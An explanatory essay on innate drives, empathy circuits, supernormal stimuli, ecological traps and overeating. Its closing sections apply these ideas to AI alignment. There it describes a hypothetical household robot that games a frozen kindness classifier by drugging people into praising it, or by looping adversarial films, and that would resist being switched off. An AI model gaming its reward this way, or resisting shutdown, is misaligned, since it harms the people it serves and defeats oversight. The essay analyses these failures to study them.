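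Another abstract on PsychTable describes J. McCabe's preliminary study of cousin marriages in Lebanon. Couples whose fathers were brothers had fewer children and more divorces than other married first cousins. Since all the couples were first cousins, growing up close together is a more likely explanation than relatedness.

Some researchers dispute the kibbutz evidence. In *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, Shor and Simchai (2009) report that people who grew up in the communal system were often attracted to their peers. Three critics argued that the same findings support the original theory, but Shor and Simchai (2012) rejected that reading. Shapiro thinks the theory has mostly held up.

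Marriage records are a crude measure of attraction. People have many reasons not to marry a classmate, and Taiwanese families regarded minor marriages as second-class from the start. The sibling questionnaires are better evidence because they compare different amounts of exposure within ordinary families. They also help rule out the possibility that children in stable, traditional families live together longer and also disapprove more of incest. Condemnation of incest rose with the years people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with one of the same sex, although that comparison included only 30 people. The findings are still correlations, and Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge that an unidentified cue closely tied to the two they studied could be responsible.

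Even these cues require some learning. A child has to recognise its mother and keep telling its playmates apart for years, so learned predictors presumably supply the inputs to the innate rule. The rule can take years to estimate relatedness because relatedness never changes, but another's pain would have to be estimated much faster because it can start and stop within a minute.

### Byrnes's account of compassion and spite

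Byrnes thinks the brain solves this problem by training a readout on a person's own feelings and then briefly using it on somebody else's. He revised the details in the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Suppose that Maya works with Zoe, who comes into the office looking upset:

1. Innate detectors in Maya's brainstem respond to Zoe's face, voice or walk and trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. Earlier versions called it a flag for thinking of another member of one's species. Through learned predictors, the reflex can also fire when Maya merely thinks of Zoe.
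2. Maya's brain already has a readout for her own stress. When she was late for a train last week, her steering subsystem produced a signal of bodily arousal, and a learned predictor found which concepts in her cortex went with it. This predictor learns only while Maya is attending to her own body. If she is reading about a furious hero, the feelings she is thinking about may not match the ones she has.
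3. The reflex draws Maya's attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. Her concepts of feelings no longer have to match her own state, so whatever she associates with Zoe can activate them. She has learned that a shaky voice goes with stress, and her concept of stress becomes weakly active.
4. The predictor responds to that concept as it would if Maya were stressed. Because the reflex is active, a gate in the steering subsystem opens and treats the signal as Zoe's feeling. The predictor's learning rate is zero at that moment, so Maya's calm body doesn't teach it that it was wrong.
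5. The steering subsystem turns the signal into a reward or a cost, depending on whether it currently treats Zoe as a friend or an enemy.

Similar predictors would cover pleasure, pain and anger. The simplest formula that fits the last step is:

reward = friendship × importance × the other person's pleasure

Friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, Zoe's pleasure runs from −1 to 1, and importance runs from 0 to 1, which Byrnes ties to Maya's own momentary arousal. If Zoe is a friend (0.8), importance is moderate (0.5) and Zoe is unhappy (−0.5), the product is −0.2, and Maya has a reason to comfort her. If Zoe is instead a rival (−0.8), the product is +0.2, and Maya enjoys her misfortune.

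Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. The reflex fires most when somebody is looking at you or talking to you, and at those moments their feelings are often about you. So over time, the circuit mostly rewards you for making people feel good about you. Praise from Tom Hanks would be especially pleasant because meeting him would be exciting.

The circuit doesn't fully explain Rita's insult, though. If Rita enjoys insulting Byrnes, her pleasure should please him too, unless another circuit has already marked her as an enemy. Byrnes leaves most of the explanation of that circuit for later work, but he suggests that it shifts people towards "friend" when good things happen in their company.

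One circuit for both drives also seems to imply that compassionate people should crave approval, but Byrnes doesn't think the two go together that closely. He explains how they could differ with an imaginary woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her view but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit is active mainly when people are thinking about her, so she learns to care about their approval more than their welfare. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since the hypothesis would fit whether or not compassion and craving approval went together. Byrnes does draw one prediction from it, which he hasn't checked, that thrill-seekers and others with weak arousal responses will tend to care more about status relative to compassion.

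He becomes less confident as the account goes on. He is as sure of innate detectors for other people as he is of detectors in general. He is fairly confident about how people read each other's feelings, though this is one of the newer parts of the account. He calls the compassion circuit "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best".

Byrnes suggests testing the account by finding an innate detector for other members of the species, such as a face detector, then tracing where its signals go and searching those areas one by one for the reflex. The monkey recordings described earlier make the first step harder, because they leave the location of any innate face detector uncertain. Byrnes guesses that the reflex might be in the medial preoptic area, where Liu and colleagues found their neurons. If researchers identified candidate cells in mice, they could briefly silence them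 while a mouse watched a cagemate in distress. If the account is right, the mouse should still recognise its cagemate but stop reacting to the distress.

Behaviour alone can't show whether an animal feels compassion. Rats will free a trapped companion if they are friendly with it, which looks compassionate, but Byrnes points out that they might just innately like happy squeaks.

### Empathy as a side effect of learning

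Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that basic empathy needs no special circuit. On this account, the brain's reward function is learned and scores latent states, like LeCun's critic. A good world model uses much the same representation for "I am in pain" and "you are in pain", since storing every concept twice would be wasteful. The reward function may therefore give both a bad score, even if it learned that score only from one's own pain.

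Millidge infers that people should empathise most with those who resemble them, and that most mammals should show some empathy. There is evidence for both. People empathise more with species closely related to humans, and rats have refused to press a lever for food when the lever also shocked another rat. Millidge also suggests that psychopaths' lack of empathy is one result of a broader difficulty in learning from reward and punishment.

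Byrnes objected in the comments that learning should remove this kind of empathy. Suppose you see somebody eat chocolate and your brain predicts a reward. You don't get one, and the error teaches your brain not to predict one next time. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he compares this with tofu and feta, which look alike. Nobody who has tasted both goes on liking feta because they like tofu.

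Suppose a small readout computes a weighted sum of two inputs, "somebody is in pain" and "this is about me". It should predict 1 when I am in pain, 0 when you are in pain, and 0 when I am comfortable. If these situations are equally common, the best weights are one third for each input. Your pain then gets a score of 0.33 however long training continues, so some empathy survives.

But the readout also predicts 0.33 when I am comfortable, and only 0.67 when I am in pain. A third input for "my pain" would let it predict all three situations correctly, and the empathy would disappear. The brain almost certainly has such an input, because it receives pain signals from its own body. So Byrnes seems right that accidental empathy shouldn't last unless something protects it.

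Millidge replied that people do become less sensitive to others' suffering with repeated exposure. He added that where empathy lasts, the brain may pass the signal to another region, which checks whether it concerns a friend or an enemy and supplies the reward. This is close to the circuit Byrnes proposes. Byrnes accepts that the concepts of one's own pain and another person's pain overlap, and his hypothesis depends on that overlap. The two disagree mainly about how much evolution had to add.

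Either mechanism would be hard to copy in a household robot, because both start from the agent's own feelings. A reader of Millidge's essay worried that AI systems would lack the necessary common ground, since they don't share our bodies. If the robot's intrinsic costs cover only a flat battery and hot motors, it might learn to respond to another robot's flat battery, but it would have little experience of its own to help it respond to a person's toothache.

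### Learning to value other people

Atzil, Gao and colleagues propose in *Growing a social brain* (2018) that babies aren't born with a brain system for social attachment. Newborns can't feed, warm or calm themselves, so a caregiver does these things for them. A baby repeatedly sees, hears and smells its mother just as its body begins to feel better. From this it learns a concept of "mommy" that predicts relief, and so comes to value her and later other people.

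In LeCun's design, affection would be part of the critic. The formula for learning it has the same form as the update rule for the girl's fear of spiders. The intrinsic costs could then be as simple as cold and hunger, and nobody would need to ground a separate social drive.

Atzil and colleagues give three kinds of evidence. Brain networks that process social information overlap with those that regulate the body. The long-distance connections in these networks are mostly missing in newborns, and major parts of one network don't become synchronised until about six months of age. Early care also affects later behaviour. When attentive rat mothers foster pups born to less attentive ones, the female pups grow up to be attentive mothers.

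This evidence shows that early care matters, but it doesn't rule out an innate social drive. The immature networks are mostly in the cortex, not in the steering subsystem. Newborns prefer face-like patterns before anyone has fed them. The isolation neurons in mice also suggest a separate need for company, although the mice were adults that had grown up with their mothers. Atzil and colleagues could reply that gentle touch helps regulate a baby's body, but touch would then have to be rewarding from the start.

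Adults can learn to value another person's happiness in roughly the way this account requires. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* describes four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, in which people came to value someone's happiness when it predicted money for themselves. USC Dornsife reports that the effect was subtle but continued after the payments stopped. These adults already cared about other people, so the experiments show that learning can adjust concern for others, but they don't show that learning can create it.

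It is also uncertain whether such learning would last. In the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*, a reader suggested that children might learn to care about others because their own welfare depends on those people. Byrnes replied that he had dropped his childhood bedtime, hobbies and religious practices after his situation changed, and that he no longer depended on his parents' health and happiness once he supported himself. If his concern for them were only a learned prediction of food and comfort, he would expect it to have faded too.

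## Supernormal stimuli and drives that misfire in new environments

Many innate drives rely on crude cues, and a crude cue can occur without the thing it usually indicates. A piece of soft cloth partly satisfies a mouse's need for company, and growing up together can make unrelated children respond to each other like siblings. Biologists have two easily confused terms for such mistakes.

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural object does. In an evolutionary trap, the environment has changed so that a formerly useful cue leads an animal to a harmful choice. Suppose a household robot's pain term responds to high-pitched sounds because people in pain often scream. If a scream scores 8 and a referee's whistle scores 10, the whistle is a supernormal stimulus. If the robot moves in with a family whose parrot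 imitates screams, it is in a trap, because each imitation still scores 8 but most screams in that house no longer mean that anybody is in pain.

An engineer could discover the problem with the whistle in a laboratory, by playing sounds to the detector, but would need to know about the house to discover the problem with the parrot. Either problem can occur without the other. A supernormal stimulus does no harm if the animal never meets it or loses little by responding, and a trap can work through a cue that is no stronger than usual.

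### Gull chicks and a red rod

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip, and the parent brings up food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied what triggers the pecking by showing young chicks model heads that differed in one feature at a time. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that the most effective object was a slender red stick, sharpened at one end, with three white bands just behind the point, though it hardly looked like a gull.

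The gull experiments became textbook examples of instinct, but Tinbergen's account of one of them changed. In 1947 he tested heads with spots of different colours, and the chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. He concluded that they had lost interest in the red spot because he had shown it far more often than the others. He then ran a second experiment in which red and black appeared equally often, found that chicks preferred red, and used the result to correct the earlier data. According to a Nature report by John Whitfield, quoted in Talpa's *The red spot*, Tinbergen was open about the correction at first but left it out of his books of 1951 and 1953.

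Tinbergen left his data sheets and models in Leiden when he moved to Oxford. The Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate compared the sheets with the publications and noticed the discrepancies, according to his former student Machteld (2013). Ten Cate's students then suggested repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) used replicas of the old models and found, as in Tinbergen's original data, that red was not the favourite when it appeared more often than the other colours. They also did the experiment that Tinbergen later described but never carried out, showing every colour equally often. This time the chicks pecked most at red, as Tinbergen had guessed, and the ranking of the other colours stayed the same.

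That replication tested the colour of the spot but not the effect of the rod. *Pecking response in lesser black-backed gull chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) tested the rod on 31 chicks of a closely related species that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. In 30 seconds, the chicks pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a card model of an adult's head.

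Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the rod resembles the parent's bill as a chick in the nest sees it, from below, with the red spot looking long and thin. Ross-Smith therefore included a model of the head as seen from below. It got only 16.2 pecks, about the same as the ordinary side view, which counts against the suggestion.

Ross-Smith then gave an ordinary model head one of the rod's features at a time. The plain head got 10.4 pecks, a head with a thin bill got 10.5, and one with a bill twice as long got 11.1. A head with a red bill got 13.9, one with three white stripes got 17.1, and the rod itself got 20.9. Most of the rod's effect therefore seems to come from its stripes and some from its colour, although people usually describe the rod as an exaggerated bill.

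The size of the effect is uncertain. In this series the chicks pecked twice as often at the rod as at the plain head, but in another series, with different chicks and different competing models, the scores were 22.0 and 20.1, which did not differ significantly. Other species may not share the preference for exaggerated bills. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman found that laughing gull chicks pecked 26.8 times a minute at a bill of normal shape and 20.7 times at a long, thin one.

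The chicks may not mistake the rod for a bill. In an earlier study of gulls by Michael Conover and Don Miller, chicks peeped at model heads but pecked at rods in near silence, as if the rods were food. Gulls often bring their youngest chicks worms, which are thin, reddish and ringed. Ross-Smith found that chicks also chose food with some of the rod's features, but could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of how the chicks' nervous system works. If the rod resembles a worm, it is a supernormal stimulus for pecking, but it doesn't exaggerate the bill, which normally triggers begging.

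### Giant eggs and the cuckoo's call

Birds also prefer some eggs that no bird of their species could lay. In the late 1930s, Nikolaas Tinbergen discovered that birds would rather brood eggs with exaggerated size, spots and colour (Nobel Prize, *Nikolaas Tinbergen*). A greylag goose uses its bill to roll a stray egg back into the nest, and *Summary classic ethology* describes how Konrad Lorenz triggered the same movement with a gigantic egg. Oystercatchers will try to sit on an artificial egg so large that they can barely stay on top of it.

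The common cuckoo is the best-known natural case. The female lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the cuckoo chick pushes out the other eggs or chicks. The foster parents then feed it about as much as they would feed a whole brood of their own.

Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether a cuckoo chick's size or its rapid call leads hosts to feed it as much as a whole brood. They replaced a host's brood with a single blackbird chick, which is about as big as a young cuckoo. Times Higher Education reported in 1998 that the hosts brought the blackbird only one chick's share of food, but brought enough for a whole brood when the researchers played a cuckoo chick's call beside it.

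*Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) explains that warbler parents judge how much food to bring from both the total area of open mouths and the amount of calling. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, so it compensates by calling like several chicks. In an invented example, four hungry warbler chicks score 4 for mouths and 4 for calls, while a cuckoo scores 2 for its mouth and 6 for its calls, so both total 8. The cuckoo's call is exaggerated for a single chick, but the parents' response is within its normal range.

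If a detector adds up several cues, an excess of one can therefore make up for a shortage of another. In a robot, a loud enough voice could outweigh a relaxed face, and the pain term would respond to a man shouting at a football match.

The cuckoo's call also does not work on every bird, so whether a stimulus is supernormal depends on the animal that receives it. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls beside the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use. Fathers fed their chicks less often than when the loudspeaker was silent, although the researchers had expected parents to bring more food. Mothers also fed them less when the calls came from cuckoos raised by reed warblers, but not significantly less when the calls came from a cuckoo raised by swallows. The cuckoo recordings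 were slightly quieter than the recordings of swallow chicks, but that cannot explain why the parents fed their chicks less than they did in silence.

### Why an exaggerated object can work better

Natural selection can shape a response only to things that animals meet. Suppose a goose's eggs are 6 cm long and the stones near its nest are 4 cm long. A circuit that scores each object as its length in centimeters minus 5, and treats anything above zero as an egg, will always choose correctly, because the egg scores 1 and the stone scores −1. The circuit would also give a 30 cm egg a score of 25, but if no goose ever meets one, selection can't remove that error. A more complicated circuit whose score peaks at exactly 6 cm would do no better around the nest.

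Learning can produce a similar bias, which psychologists call peak shift. In 1959 Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not for pecking at one with a slightly longer wavelength. When he then tested other wavelengths, the pigeons pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which had never earned them food but was further from the unrewarded wavelength than 550 was.

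*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* explains such results with two bell-shaped curves, a positive one around the rewarded stimulus and a negative one around the punished one. For the goose, the response to an object x centimetres long might be:

response(x) = 10 × e^(−(x − 6)²/8) − 8 × e^(−(x − 4)²/8)

The first term spreads the goose's approval of eggs to objects of similar length, and the second spreads its rejection of stones.

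| Length | Positive term | Negative term | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm (stone) | 6.1 | 8.0 | −1.9 |
| 5 cm | 8.8 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 cm (real egg) | 10.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 7 cm | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| 8 cm | 6.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 cm | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The real egg loses almost half its score because it is close to the stone. An egg 7 cm long loses much less, so it gets the strongest response, although the goose has never seen one. Without the stones, the response would peak at the real egg. This agrees with *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, which notes that animals trained with a single rewarded stimulus respond most to the stimuli closest to it.

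The two rules for eggs make different predictions about extreme stimuli. A giant egg gets almost no response under the formula with two curves, while the score based on length alone keeps rising as the egg gets longer. *Endless forms of sexual selection* includes both patterns among the biases that can favour exaggerated signals, such as longer tails in birds. Ross-Smith's gulls pecked most at rods of intermediate thickness. They pecked 13.3 times at a rod 1 mm thick, about 18.6 times at rods of 3 mm and 4.5 mm, and 15.7 times at one of 12 mm.

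Peak shift can also be small. The bumblebees in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* learned to visit one stimulus and avoid another. Afterwards they visited a stimulus one step beyond the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one, but not more often.

A newly hatched gull has had no such training, so peak shift in the strict sense can't explain its preference for rods. Selection might have had a similar effect over many generations if chicks that pecked at the wrong things left fewer descendants. Some researchers regard supernormal responses and peak shift as essentially the same thing, and Ross-Smith suggests placing them on a continuum based on how much they depend on experience.

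The preference may also have carried over from another activity. Females of several fish species prefer red males, perhaps because their ancestors benefited from noticing red food. The gulls would be another example if they peck at the rod because it looks like a worm.

These explanations do not imply that animals always prefer bigger things. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, 35 of 46 newly hatched domestic chicks first approached the larger of two red stimuli. In a second experiment, 24 of 40 first approached the smaller stimuli, a result not significantly different from chance.

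Similarly, a readout trained to separate people in pain from people who are comfortable may give its highest score to a face more contorted than any real one, because that face lies further from the comfortable faces. The robot might never see such a face in an ordinary house unless something deliberately searches for one.

### When the environment breaks a cue

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles beside a road in Western Australia trying to mate with short brown beer bottles, which Australians call stubbies. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes how the males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females.

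Two researchers put four stubby beer bottles on open ground. Their 1983 paper, quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), reports that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in total, and each stayed until someone removed it. One held on while ants bit its genitals.

A stubby is a plausible supernormal stimulus because it is brown and shiny like a female beetle but much larger, and small bumps on its base reflect light in much the same way as the pits on her wing cases. It is also a trap. For most of the species' history, a large, shiny, brown object on the ground was probably a female, but now it may be a discarded bottle, on which a male wastes time and may die.

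The evidence for the trap is better than the evidence for the supernormal stimulus. Gwynne and Rentz did not give males a choice between a bottle and a female, so they didn't show that males respond more strongly to the bottle than to a female. They warned that litter could interfere with the beetles' mating system but did not measure its effect on the population.

Sea turtle hatchlings are a clearer example of such a trap. They dig themselves out of the sand, mostly at night, and have to reach the water before predators or the morning sun kill them. They crawl towards the lower, brighter part of the horizon and away from tall, dark shapes. This rule works on a natural beach because the sky over the sea is usually brighter than the dunes and trees behind the nest. Lights from a beachside hotel can make the land side brighter, so the same rule can lead the hatchlings inland.

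Nothing has gone wrong in the turtle's eyes or in its drive to crawl towards light. What has changed is the probability p that light leads to the sea. The expected value of following a cue is:

expected value = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the sea is worth 10 and crawling inland is worth −10. If light leads to the sea 95% of the time, following it is worth 9 on average. If hotel lights reduce this to 40%, following light is worth −2 on average, and a hatchling that crawled in a random direction might do better.

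Mayflies have a similar problem with roads. They grow up in water, live for a day or so as adults, and must find water again to lay their eggs. They recognise it by its reflected light, which vibrates mostly horizontally. Dry asphalt reflects light in the same way, so mayflies also lay eggs on roads, where the eggs dry out. In 1998 György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics put sheets of different materials on a road beside a stream in Hungary where mayflies were mating and laying eggs. The insects swarmed over shiny black plastic but ignored aluminium foil, which reflects more light but does not polarise it horizontally.

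Some mayflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Asphalt can polarise light more strongly than a stream does, so a road may be a supernormal stimulus for them. Ecologists call an ecological trap severe if animals prefer the harmful option to the good one, and an equal-preference trap if they choose both equally often. In a severe trap, mayflies may keep laying eggs on the road even when there is a stream beside it.

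### How animals escape

An animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives the mistake, recognizes it as a mistake, and gets another chance. A turtle hatchling usually makes the journey to the sea only once, and a mayfly dies before its eggs fail to hatch. A gull chick can learn much faster because it finds out within seconds whether pecking at something brings food.

Animals can sometimes learn to avoid a fatal mistake if people first expose them to a survivable version of it. In 1935 Australians introduced the cane toad, which is about the size and shape of edible frogs but highly poisonous. Northern quolls, small marsupial predators, attack the toads and die. In 2010 Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine reported feeding captive quolls a small dead toad laced with a nausea-inducing drug. After their release, these quolls were less likely to attack toads and survived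 longer than untrained ones.

Evolution can also weaken a harmful response, if individuals inherit different versions of it and enough of them survive to breed. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine found in 2006 that red-bellied black snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat them than snakes from toad-free areas. The researchers couldn't teach inexperienced snakes to avoid the toads, which suggests that the difference was inherited. The difference had developed in at most about 70 years.

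Moths provide a similar example with light. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected young caterpillars of the ermine moth from places with bright night skies and places with dark ones, raised them under the same conditions, and released the adults near a lamp. They reported in 2016 that moths from the brighter places flew to the lamp about 30% less often. Sea turtles take decades to mature, so their populations can't adapt as quickly. Towns can change the turtles' environment instead by shielding lamps or using amber light, which attracts most hatchlings less.

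A preference that evolves in a new environment can also become a trap when that environment changes again. In a meadow in Nevada, Edith's checkerspot butterflies evolved a preference for laying eggs on a European plantain that cattle ranchers had introduced, which was a better host for their caterpillars than the native plant. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan reported in 2018 that when the ranchers removed the cattle, tall grass shaded the plantain, the caterpillars became too cold, and the population died out. Butterflies from elsewhere later recolonised the meadow and used the native plant.

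If a parrot's noise triggered a robot's immutable pain term, neither learning nor evolution could correct the response. The critic would learn the same mistake. The world model might learn, as a person would, that the parrot is making the noise, but the cost could not use that knowledge. The robot's owners would have to wait for a new version of the cost or remove the parrot.

### Food that people overeat

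Popular writers use "supernormal stimulus" much more loosely than biologists do. Deirdre Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) extends the idea to junk food, television and pornography. To show that a snack is a supernormal stimulus in the strict sense, researchers would have to identify an innate response, exaggerate the cue that triggers it, and find a stronger response to the exaggerated version than to natural food. They would also have to rule out learning as the cause of the stronger response, which is hard with adults who have eaten such snacks since childhood.

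The best experiments on modern food instead compare diets of ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products such as packaged cakes, sausages and soft drinks, with diets of less processed food. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health and eat as much as they liked of each diet for two weeks. The meals offered in both diets contained similar amounts of calories, sugar, salt and fibre. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* reports that people ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, and gained weight on it but lost weight on the other. In a later trial, nine Japanese men ate about 814 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet.

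These effects are large, but processing may not be their only cause. The same review points out that the American diets contained very different dishes, such as ravioli and baked cod, and that the Japanese diets differed in fibre. Hall's participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, which is some evidence against the idea that people eat ultra-processed food because it tastes better than anything in nature.

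In a larger trial in 2025, both diets followed British nutritional guidelines. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 overweight or obese adults in England received each diet for eight weeks and ate as much as they liked. They lost weight on both diets, but more on the minimally processed one (2.06%) than on the ultra-processed one (1.05%). Before the trial, they got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food, so the ultra-processed trial diet was probably healthier than what they normally ate.

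Another trial, by Jessica Preston and colleagues, gave 43 young men an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for three weeks each. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* reports no significant difference in calories eaten. This is weak evidence about appetite, because the researchers assigned the men either adequate or excess calories and had no objective way to check what they ate at home. The men weighed less after the minimally processed diet, while their weight did not change significantly on the ultra-processed diet.

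Two further experiments compared ultra-processed diets with each other to look for specific causes. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 adults two such diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. Eating speed affected how many calories people ate throughout the two weeks. Food that needs little chewing may reach the stomach before the signals that end a meal take effect. In that case, people would overeat because the signals come too late rather than because the food presents an exaggerated cue.

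Protein content also affects how much people eat. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults spent 54 hours on each of two ultra-processed diets that they found equally palatable. They ate 196 fewer calories a day on average when the food contained 30% protein instead of 13%. But they still took in 18% more energy than they used on the higher-protein diet, compared with 32% more on the lower-protein one.

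All of these trials are small and short. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that they included roughly 10 to 55 people and lasted two days to eight weeks. They support the claim that some ultra-processed diets make people eat more, at least for a while, but they don't identify an innate detector that responds more strongly to a biscuit than to any fruit.

In a 2018 experiment by Alexandra DiFeliceantonio, Dana Small and colleagues, hungry adults bid money for snacks that contained mostly fat, mostly carbohydrate, or both. They bid more for the combination, even though the snacks had the same number of calories and people liked them equally well. The striatum also responded more strongly to the combination than to either nutrient alone. Few natural foods are rich in both, so this could be a supernormal response. But the participants had eaten cakes and chocolate all their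 lives, so their response may reflect what they had learned about how such foods affect the body.

The idea of a trap fits human eating better. A sweet taste still usually indicates sugar, and sugar still provides energy, but extra energy that used to help people survive a lean season now often contributes to disease. A diet drink breaks an earlier link, the one between sweetness and sugar. In a robot, an engineer would correct the first problem by changing the weight given to energy in the cost, and the second by improving the sensor.

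### Drugs that bypass the detector

Most addictive drugs work differently from junk food, though the two are often listed together. A cake affects the brain through the tongue, the nose and the gut. The body converts heroin into substances that activate opioid receptors in the brain directly. Cocaine blocks the molecular pump that normally removes released dopamine, so dopamine builds up. Neither drug has to resemble anything a person's ancestors valued. A supernormal stimulus is like a whistle that the robot's pain term scores higher than a scream, whereas a drug is like a wire that changes the score after the term has computed it.

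A better detector would therefore not protect the robot, because somebody could still overwrite its output even if the engineer had trained it on every sound in the world. The robot whose faulty software recorded a battery cost of zero had this problem, although its gauge was accurate.

Bypassing the detector might also disrupt learning. Under the update rule described earlier, an animal stops learning about a reward once it can predict that reward. If food is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the prediction goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and levels off at 1. In 2004 David Redish proposed that drugs such as cocaine prevent this leveling off by producing a surge of dopamine that no prediction can cancel. If the drug keeps the error at 0.5 or more, the prediction rises by at least 0.25 with every dose and reaches at least 5 after 20 doses. The drug's learned value would eventually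 exceed that of anything else.

Normally, if a rat already knows that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue that appears alongside the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. In Redish's model, cocaine always produces a surprise, so rats should learn about the second cue when the reward is cocaine. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007, and the rats learned little about the second cue. The simplest version of the model is therefore probably wrong, though drugs clearly affect the dopamine system.

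Drugs that act directly on the brain's reward circuits also don't always produce the strongest response. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and one that gave them water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. They found that 94% of the rats preferred the saccharin. Using a US survey from the early 1990s, James Anthony and colleagues estimated that about 17% of people who had ever used cocaine, and 23% of those who had used heroin, had become dependent on the drug.

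## When a planner searches for the errors of a fixed detector

A gull chick pecks at a striped red rod because a biologist put one in front of it, without first comparing thousands of objects to find the one that excites its nervous system most. A planner does compare the predicted results of different actions, so if the cost function gives one result too good a score, the planner will tend to choose the actions that lead there.

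The effect of a detector's error depends on whether it raises or lowers the cost. The household robot would avoid the referee's whistle that sets off its pain term, because the whistle raises its cost. But its planner would favour any situation in which a person in pain scores zero or a joyless room scores as joyful. An animal meets such errors about as often as its surroundings produce them, whereas a planner's chance of finding one grows with the number of plans it considers.

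### A frozen classifier for kindness

LeCun did not specify how the cost module would recognise joy, praise or pain, so Byrnes guessed at a method in his critique of LeCun's paper. The robot first records video while it moves around at random. Paid workers then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby feel joy, whether the robot has human company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain. Engineers take a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counted negatively, and train a neural network to predict it from the video. They then freeze this network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and put it in the cost module.

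The ratings supply the target that a readout needs, so this method could work reasonably well for ordinary scenes. Byrnes's first example of a failure is a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until they deliriously thank it over and over. The classifier might give this scene full marks for company, interaction, joy and praise, and zero for pain. Those marks might even be accurate. A careful person answering the same five questions could give the same marks, so better training data would not fix the problem, which is that the engineers asked the wrong questions.

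In his second example, the classifier itself is wrong. The robot finds that films of happy people get a good score, although nobody in the room is happy. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain changes to the picture's texture raise the score much further. Machine learning researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. An attacker normally makes them to fool somebody else's classifier, but this robot is fooling part of itself. The film is harmless until people want to switch it off, because the robot then has a reason to stop them.

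The film illustrates the first of two generalisation problems that Byrnes describes. The classifier learned from frames recorded early in the robot's life but has to score whatever the robot perceives later. In the second, the critic learned from the robot's past intrinsic costs but has to score plans unlike anything the robot has done. An agent that can invent new technology can consider some very strange plans, and if the critic badly underestimates the cost of one, the search is likely to find that plan.

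Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a critic might predict great joy from filling the house with laughing gas, even if the classifier would give the real scene a very bad score. The critic would learn from that score only after the robot had released the gas.

In LeCun's design, the classifier would read latent states instead of video frames. Byrnes thinks this might make the first problem less severe, but it could also make labelling much harder. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of the two the latent state represents, and the labellers can't see that.

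### Choosing from 10 plans and from 10,000

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact numerical example with five possible outputs. The same numbers can apply to five kinds of plan a robot might use to cheer up a family. The robot's planner draws candidate plans at random, scores each for joy and carries out the one with the highest score.

| Plan | Share of candidates | Actual joy | Classifier score |
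|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy the kitchen | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Cook dinner | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Play a comedy full of laughing faces | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Play an edited film on a loop | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On average, a random plan produces 0.31 of joy and gets a score of 0.30. An engineer who tested the classifier on random plans would find almost no bias, because the large errors are in the two rarest kinds of plan.

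With 10 candidates, there is a 5% chance that one of them is the edited film, so the robot usually cooks dinner. With 10,000, the film is almost certainly among them, and the robot always chooses it.

| Candidates | Average score of the chosen plan | Average joy | Share of the score due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 90% |

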